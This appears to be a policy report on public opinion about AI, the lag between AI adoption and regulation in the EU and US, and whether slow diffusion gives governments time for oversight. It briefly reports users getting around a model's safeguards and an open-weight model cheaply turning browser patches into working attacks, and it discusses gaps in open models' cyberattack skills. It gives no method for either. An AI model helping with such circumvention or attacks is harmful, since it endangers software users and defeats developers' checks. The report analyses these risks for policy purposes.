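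Frequent users are much more positive about AI than other people are. NORC found that 66% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives thought it would make society better, compared with 19% of those who never used it. Daily users were also more likely than those who never used AI to have at least some trust in the information it provides (80% versus 20%).

NORC suggests that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it. But people who already trusted AI would also be more likely to start using it, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

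Hardly anyone used a chatbot before ChatGPT. If use explained the whole difference in optimism between users and never-users, only around 19% of people would have expected AI to improve society in 2022, the same share as among never-users today. Use would then have raised that share to the 37% that NORC found in 2025. But Pew, which asked a different question, found that excitement about AI fell from 15% to 9%. Either use has a much smaller effect than the comparison between users and never-users implies, or bad news about AI has cancelled it out.

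NORC also notes that opinion barely changed between August and November 2025. This is a weak test of whether use changes opinion, because the share of people who never used AI fell by only four points in those months. Even if use accounted for the whole difference in optimism between users and non-users, the optimistic share would have risen by about one point, too little to detect in a survey of 1,100 people.

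A better test is to compare groups that use chatbots about equally. These figures are from Gottfried and colleagues, with people over 65 added for contrast.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect it to be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Upper-income adults | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Adults under 30 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Adults 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |

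The first three groups have similar rates of use but very different opinions. Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely to use chatbots as those over 65, and they are also more likely to expect harm. Men and women now use chatbots at about the same rate too, but 22% of men expect AI to be good for society, compared with 11% of women.

Worry about jobs may explain some of the young people's pessimism. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is rising and that they worry AI will take jobs. With most of their careers ahead of them, they have more to lose than retired people do. But in a December 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026) found that people under 30 were both the most likely to feel strongly anxious about AI and more excited about it than older generations were.

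### Why people use what they don't approve of

Research on why people take up software gives little reason to expect use and approval to move together. The best-known theory is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It explains people's intention to use a system by whether they believe it will help them do their job better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). In Davis's studies of 152 users, current use of a program correlated more strongly with perceived usefulness (0.63) than with perceived ease of use (0.45).

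In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues combined this model with seven others. In the combined version, people's intention to use a system depends on how much they expect it to help, how easy they expect it to be, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. Actual use depends on intention and on practical conditions, such as having the right equipment. The model accounted for about 70% of the variation in intentions among the office workers they studied. A 2012 version for consumers added enjoyment, price and habit.

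"Acceptance" in these models means use or the intention to use, not approval. The original model included attitude, but only a person's feeling about using the system themselves. Later versions dropped it because it added little. People intended to use programs that helped them at work even when they didn't much like them.

That matches a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, in which 61% of chatbot users thought chatbots helped their productivity, but a quarter enjoyed using them "not too much" or "not at all".

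The models don't include people's views on whether AI is good for society. Those views could still matter indirectly, for example if someone's friends disapprove of chatbots, and they keep some people from using AI at all. Verasight found that 22% of adults never used AI tools, and 29% of those gave concern about AI's effect on society as a reason. That is about 6% of all adults, far fewer than the half who are more concerned than excited about AI.

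People can consistently use a tool and want the law to restrain it. Most drivers, for example, support speed limits. A translator might use a chatbot to keep up with competitors while believing that chatbots will ruin the profession. Giving it up alone would mean losing work without saving anyone else's job, because the harm depends on what everyone does. Only a rule that also applied to competitors could remove that disadvantage and protect the profession.

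### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% want less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more, as do most of the heaviest AI users. Navigator works with progressive groups, but other pollsters have found similar results. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

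These questions don't ask people to consider the drawbacks of regulation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes two that do. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. When Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose, 58% thought it more important to advance science and medicine through AI, and 41% to protect affected industries through regulation. People do support more regulation, but less firmly than the largest figures suggest.

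People also doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence that it would, up from 62% in 2024. Some of this doubt has more to do with party politics than with AI. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that over the same period the share without confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, and suggests that the change of president may be the reason.

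Distrust of companies is steadier. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, although the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third to a half in between. That may be why Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry.

### What non-users say, and what happened with the internet

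About half of adults told Pew they didn't use chatbots, and 67% of those said they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who were "not at all likely" to. Besides lack of interest, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 3% were put off by what other people would think.

Americans once said much the same about the internet. *Who's Not Online* (Lenhart, 2000) found that half of adults had no internet access, and that 57% of those didn't plan to get it. More than half of the people offline thought the internet was dangerous, and about half thought they weren't missing anything.

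About 28% of all adults had planned to stay offline. By 2015 only 15% of adults were offline for any reason, according to AFP's *Still offline* (2015), and by 2021 Pew put the share at 7%. So at least three-quarters of those who had planned to stay offline must have gone online or died.

Deaths matter here because so many refusers were old. In 2000, 74% of offline adults over 50 had no plans to get access. People aged 65 and over in 2015 had been about 50 and over in 2000. Allowing for deaths, roughly two-thirds of them had been offline then, so about half of the whole group had been offline with no plans to get access. In 2015, about 43% of the group were still offline. The surveys didn't follow individuals, and some of those still offline had once planned to get access, but most of the older refusers who were still alive seem to have stayed offline.

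Others changed their minds quickly. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) reports that 56% of non-users in 2002 said they would probably or definitely never go online. The percentage was almost the same in 2000, but there were more non-users then, so the share of all adults who said this fell from about 28% to about 22%, though Pew also changed the question between the two surveys.

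Lenhart's own forecast was quite good. She took the refusals as a sign that growth would slow, but thought the internet might still reach the telephone's 94% "perhaps in a generation". Growth did slow, from about eight percentage points a year in the late 1990s to little more than two a year between 2000 and 2015, and 93% of adults were online by 2021. The refusals were a fairly good indicator of how long adoption would take, but a poor one of how many people would eventually go online.

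The same may be true of chatbots, though price is a much smaller obstacle for them. In 2000, 39% of people offline said the internet was too expensive, and falling prices later removed that obstacle for many of them. Only 3% of the non-users in the Verasight poll said AI was too expensive. Another 48% said they hadn't found a use for it, which better products might change but lower prices won't.

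The internet precedent also concerns only use. Nobody should infer from it that people who start using chatbots will come to approve of AI.

### Asking for advice and letting AI decide

Many people now ask chatbots about serious matters. ABC News cites a poll by KFF, a health research organization, in which 29% of adults used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. Yet *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

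How much control people have probably explains much of the difference. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash can ignore the answer or see a doctor, but a patient whose hospital relies on AI for a diagnosis may not know about it and can't easily refuse. Yam and colleagues found people generally open to AI in administrative and medical tasks as long as a human reviews its work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on insurance claims, where a mistake could leave someone with a large bill.

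Worry about control shows up outside medicine too. In the Verasight poll, 63% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about the loss of human oversight, while about half were that concerned about job losses.

Figures for companionship again depend on the definition. In the Pew survey, 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% used them for emotional support, as did one in five adults under 30. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* describes a survey with a much broader definition, which found in May 2026 that 27% of adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with AI. Of that group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users.

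The Elon survey also shows that taking advice from AI can be hard to distinguish from delegating decisions to it. Among the people who used AI socially or emotionally, 41% had consulted it about major financial questions, 31% about family matters such as whether to have children, and 11% about how to vote. Formally, they still made these decisions themselves, but someone who always follows a chatbot's advice has handed over the decision in practice. Polls about comfort with AI would not capture this.

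People may get used to AI making decisions, as they got used to asking it questions. The medical polls don't show this yet. Since 2022, young adults, who use chatbots more than older people, have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on patients' health.

### Countries with more trust

The American pattern isn't universal. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, but only 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. The level depends on how the question is worded, since a Pew survey the same year found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. But Stanford HAI reports high trust in Southeast Asia on several measures.

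Trust and use sometimes go together, as in Singapore, which is near the top on both. But in France, only 42% of people trust the government to regulate AI, and Microsoft estimates that use is well above the American level. Indonesia and Mexico have high trust, although use in poorer countries is generally low. Income and internet access matter more than trust in many places.

A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, also in the Stanford report, appears to show a closer connection between use and trust. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI regularly at work, and trust there was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and 40 to 48% trusted it. But the survey was online, and its respondents in poorer countries were more urban and better educated than the general population. Such people may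 well be both keener on AI and more likely to use it.

Changes over time are the best evidence that acceptance might catch up with use. Across the countries Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, with gains of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. The list of countries changed a little over those years, which could affect the overall figure but not the rises within single countries.

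People seem to be learning that AI products are useful without becoming less worried about them. The share who said the products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when concern also jumped in the United States, and it was still 52% in 2025. Approval can be said to lag behind use only if the gap between them is closing. American concern hasn't fallen since 2023, so there is no trend from which to estimate when approval would catch up.

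Four years is a short time, and opinion could still change. To find out how using AI affects people's opinion of it, pollsters would have to question the same people before they start using it and again a year or two later. Pew and NORC both run standing panels that would allow this.

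## How long do laws take to catch up with a technology in wide use?

In four well-known American cases, laws took anywhere from no time to nearly half a century to catch up. Chatbots are near the short end of that range so far. The first state laws on companion chatbots took effect about two years after a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT. But Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced AI, and the European Union has postponed the most demanding part of its AI law until at least December 2027.

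Regulatory lag is the wait between a technology's wide use and binding rules on it. The usual explanation is the "pacing problem", the idea that law changes more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the term to Moses (2007) and Marchant and colleagues (2011), and attributes the problem to how legal institutions work.

When laws change slowly, a technology can be left with rules that no longer fit it, or with no rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976. Congress tried to write the act so that it didn't depend on any particular technology, but home video recorders still led to disputes that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

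### Four American precedents

In the table, a technology is in wide use once a quarter of households or people have it. This threshold is arbitrary, but a different one would not change the order much.

| Technology and first major federal law | First mass-market product | Use when the law passed | Rules took effect | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | Scheduled airline, 1914 | About 6,000 airline passengers a year | End of 1926 | Rules came decades before wide use |
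| Radio: Radio Act, February 1927 | Commercial station, 1920 | About 24% of households | February 1927 | None |
| Cars: National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, September 1966 | Ford Model T, 1908 | About 80% of households | January 1968 | Nearly 50 years |
| Children's privacy online: Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, October 1998 | Commercial internet, 1995 | About 30% of people | April 2000 | About 2 years |

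Congress acted early on aviation because the industry asked it to. Stunt pilots in surplus military planes kept crashing, which scared off passengers and insurers. Aircraft makers hoped federal licenses for pilots and planes would make flying respectable.

The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to have a license, but Congress wrote it before radio had an audience, mainly with ships and telegraph operators in mind. In 1926 a court ruled that the law didn't let the government decide which frequencies stations used. Around 200 new stations went on the air within months, and many of them drowned out other stations. Congress replaced the law in February 1927, but most of the interference wasn't sorted out until a new frequency plan took effect in November 1928.

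The 1966 car law was a response to road deaths, which were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of the cars as well as the drivers. States had set speed limits and licensed drivers since early in the century, so only the rules on how manufacturers built cars came this late.

In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reported that nearly nine in ten of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information. Congress passed the children's privacy law four months later, and the rules took effect 18 months after that.

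*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI-controlled machines, divides the delay into observational, institutional and distributive lags. These are roughly the time it takes to see what is happening, to respond, and to deal with who gains and who loses. With cars, officials had counted the deaths for decades, so nearly all of the delay was institutional. Congress moved quickly on children's privacy once it had the evidence.

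An average of these cases would be misleading, because they are all famous and all ended with a law, so they leave out every technology that Congress never regulated. The lag also depends heavily on which law is counted. Counting the 1912 act would put radio's rules eight years ahead of its first commercial station, and counting state speed limits would make the law on cars early too. The lag would be much longer for online privacy if adults were counted instead of children, because Congress had passed no general law on adults' privacy online by 2025.

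### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on April 21, 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots didn't fit easily into this scheme, because people can use the same one to plan dinner or rank job applicants.

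EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT came out. They agreed on a joint position on December 6, 2022, within a week of its release, but left the detailed requirements for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of these models, and the final deal that December included a version of them. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

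The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on August 1, 2024, but it set later dates for most of its duties, between February 2025 and August 2027. The EU has since moved several of those dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
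| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of general-purpose models had binding duties two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, although the European Commission couldn't fine them for violations until August 2026.

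The changes come from the digital omnibus, a law the Commission proposed on November 19, 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, did so on June 29. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Postponing part of the AI Act took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the act itself.

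According to the regulation, the delay was due to late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply, and late preparation of the national authorities that would check compliance. The legislature had finished its work two years earlier. Much of a regulatory lag can therefore come after a law has passed, although people usually think of the pacing problem as a legislature failing to keep up with inventors.

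The postponement will also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without complying, which it couldn't have done under the original date.

The same regulation shows that the EU can move faster. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the Council's announcement of its final approval, the ban on systems that make nude images of real people applies from December 2026, about four months after the regulation was published. Such a ban is much easier to introduce than the high-risk rules because it doesn't need a long list of standards and inspectors first.

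### States move first

In the United States, most new AI rules have come from the states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, which keep up something like a personal relationship with the user. Three of the laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Parents had sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and all twelve laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

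All twelve also require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that several states require a reminder every three hours, and that Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

State laws on companion chatbots took much less time than the EU's AI Act. A California senator introduced that state's bill in January 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon and Washington passed theirs in March 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A company can add a reminder or a link to a crisis hotline fairly quickly, whereas the EU's high-risk rules require risk management, documentation and often a formal assessment.

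States have also passed new laws to improve on their first ones. New York's original law had no special protections for minors. On October 28, 2026, the governor signed another that bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on January 1, about two months later. In September, California passed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

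Whether these laws are late depends on which technology they regulate. The states were late to regulate chatbots in general, since a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT by about early 2024 and New York's first law took effect in November 2025. But they were early to regulate AI companions, because only 16% of adults had ever used AI for companionship as of July 2025. Tobey and colleagues note that most of the laws cover only bots that act like people and sustain a relationship, but five states use broader language that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business uses.

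Utah acted earlier than any of them, with a binding but very modest rule. Since May 2024, businesses there have had to tell customers, if asked, that they are dealing with generative AI.

### Washington's orders and bills

The federal government also acted fairly early. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

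On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the old requirement, except that it is voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Some of the American lag is therefore a policy choice, which the pacing problem doesn't explain.

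Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). By mid-October the government had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, American developers may already face something close to a binding rule, but outsiders can't easily tell when it began or what it requires because they can't read the framework.

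Congress has done less. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them on request. Broader bills have stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 2026.

Three major bills on the most advanced AI models were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

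| Bill | Main approach | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, they would not apply until July 2028.

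Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI, but it is ordinary for a law. The children's privacy rules took exactly as long, and the first car safety standards took about 16 months. The bill seems designed to address Hashim's objection, since it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### How many people started using ChatGPT in the meantime

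The next table lists the main dates with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. The user figures come from OpenAI's announcements around those dates, except the January 2026 figure, which is a linear interpolation between the announcements before and after it.

| Date | Law | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Not yet released |
| June 2023 | European Parliament backs duties on general-purpose models | At most 100 million |
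| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 200 million |
| February 2025 | AI Act's first bans apply; California's bill is a few days old | 400 million |
| August 2025 | AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply | 700 million |
| January 2026 | California's companion chatbot law applies | About 900 million |
| September 2026 | California passes its audit law | 1.2 billion |
| December 2027 | AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | |

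ChatGPT gained about 400 million weekly users between the proposal of the AI Act and the date its first bans applied. It gained at least 600 million between the Parliament's vote on duties for general-purpose models and the date those duties applied, and about 500 million while California's bill became law and took effect. The high-risk rules were proposed before ChatGPT existed and are still more than a year from applying, though ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion users.

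These totals make the lag look worse than it was for the people each law protects. Most ChatGPT users live outside both California and the EU. Pew found that the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose by about ten percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026. If California was typical, roughly three million more of its about 30 million adults had used it by the end of that period. The EU's high-risk rules mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, so postponing them doesn't affect someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe.

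User numbers are an even poorer measure for the three federal bills, which address dangers from the most advanced models. Those dangers depend more on what the models can do than on how many people chat with them. For example, a model that could help someone attack a power grid would be a problem even if it had only a thousand users.

### When governments act within days

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and that nothing kept young children off the service. In response, OpenAI cut off access in Italy. It restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training.

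The American government acted faster still in June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing unnamed officials, that two days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House about users getting around the model's safeguards. The next day, June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

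The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. But Anthropic couldn't tell users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* gives a simpler reason for lifting it, that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Both could be true. If the added safeguards were the reason, the controls did what the government wanted in less than three weeks.

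Neither government had to pass a new law. Italy used the EU's general data protection rules, which the Commission had proposed in 2012 and which had applied since 2018. The United States used export-control powers that also predated ChatGPT. Laws on privacy, fraud and dangerous products applied to chatbots from the start. The lag is in rules written specifically for AI, and it matters most for problems that older laws don't cover.

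Applying older laws to a new technology can also be slow. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. ChatGPT had been out for almost four years by then, and the courts had not yet decided whether those laws apply as the states claim.

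## Does slow adoption give more time to oversee AI?

Slow adoption gives governments more time to oversee AI where harm depends on organizations changing how they work, as it mostly does in hospitals, banks and offices. It gives them very little extra time to guard against hackers, who need only one copy of a capable model, or against accidents inside the companies that build AI. New capabilities have recently taken about two to seven months to get from the best models that companies control to ones that anyone can download, and few laws pass and take effect that quickly.

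### The case for yes

The best-known argument that society has time to oversee AI is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its use, so a better model in a laboratory changes little until someone turns it into a product and people rearrange their work around it. How quickly that happens depends on how fast people and institutions can change. If that is right, regulators can move much more slowly than the laboratories, as long as they keep up with use.

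Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications that help organizations make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these applications still use simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

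Complex models can fail in ways that tests don't catch, which is one reason for the delay. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

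Developers also need real-world experience, which can be slow to get. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that other high-stakes systems will first have to be shown to work in minor jobs, which would expose many faults before the systems could do much damage.

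They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. They recommend measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They reject "nonproliferation", or restricting who can have powerful AI, because they think it is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on a few companies. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one appeared.

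The evidence on work has held up fairly well, since AI still assists only 5 or 6% of American work hours. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and this is now truer of institutions than of individuals. About three in ten American adults use AI at least monthly for health information, which they can do without a hospital's approval.

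Slow diffusion is also a poor reason to postpone laws on harms that are already happening. The Jotwell review points out that the argument from slow diffusion doesn't apply to laws on problems like deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider slow regulation a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They say that slowing change "can buy valuable time" to shape those effects, but they object to delay for its own sake, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would also like faster drug trials so that AI's discoveries reach patients sooner. They therefore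 hope to remove some of the delays that help regulators.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Criminals can misuse AI without reorganizing an institution such as a hospital, so a different delay matters for them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this delay the "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that the most advanced models can do something dangerous and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, society knows roughly what is coming and can prepare for it.

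Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability gets much cheaper. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, which need enormous data centers, but not of everyone who could build a model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Building such a model may take a huge computing cluster at first but only a gaming computer a couple of years later.

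Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting them earlier. Toner supports both. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Her suggestions for using such buffers include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power and water companies improve their security.

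Open-weight models roughly indicate when the buffer ends. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and can monitor users or cut them off.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. Kimi's developer had published the weights on November 4, when the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day for every day without a better open model, so 64 days is the better estimate of how long people had to wait for an open-weight model with that level of ability.

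General scores may be a poor guide to dangerous skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months later. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, a software organization that promotes open-source AI, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

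| Estimate | What it compares | How far behind open-weight models are |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 2026 | General ability, when Kimi's weights came out | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
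| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |

AISI thinks the gap it found between open and closed models has broadly held since July. But in Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is unlikely, because copying a leader is easier than overtaking one, but the gap could well get shorter.

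These gaps only approximate Toner's buffer. The real buffer is longer if a company tests a model and warns people before releasing it, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It may also be longer for some criminals, because running the largest open models takes expensive hardware. It is shorter if criminals can get around a closed model's safeguards.

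A few months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or put most new laws into effect. California's companion chatbot law, one of the quicker ones, took effect about a year after the bill was introduced. Governments will therefore have to rely mostly on existing powers and budgets in that time.

Some evidence suggests that defenders are using the extra time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. The wave strained security teams, but Lambert reads this as a sign that the system is working, because people are putting more effort into finding and fixing flaws. However, a disclosure helps users only once they install the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open-weight model could cheaply turn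 published fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

### The case for no

The simplest objection is that some harms need very few users. Suppose one person in a million would use AI to attack a hospital's computers. If only 10% of the public used AI instead of 50%, the number of attackers would fall by less than four-fifths, because attackers have a stronger reason than most people to seek it out. They also avoid the compliance reviews and staff retraining that can slow adoption in organizations.

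Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can skip the slow process of organizational adoption, and say their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They note that automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people for years, and that defenders came to rely on these tools even though anyone could download them. They also concede that the early internet had a rough period when teenagers took down major websites. Schools, hospitals and small government offices could go through a similar period with AI.

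The two Princeton researchers estimate that nonproliferation can achieve a delay of a few months at most, so they give priority to resilience. The buffer figures support their estimate. But a few months could greatly help someone who is fixing a specific flaw, and Toner favors short delays for that reason. She disagrees with the researchers less than the word "nonproliferation" suggests, because they also think limited restrictions can help in the short run.

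A second problem with the argument that slow adoption gives more time for oversight is that a new model's first users are its developers. They can use it for research months before the public can, when adoption by any ordinary measure is zero. Lawfare warns that a review tied to a model's release misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from use inside the company. The current American framework has this weakness, since it offers the government access up to 30 days before release. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues describe a future in which AI improves quickly in laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. They note that some experts find this especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until a company decided to deploy what it had built.

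Consumer chatbots are a third problem, because half of American adults were using them before most of the rules written for them took effect. This use is probably trivial for most people, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night can come to harm without any company changing how it works, so the slow stage of diffusion does not delay harms of this kind.

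### Could AI shorten the remaining delays?

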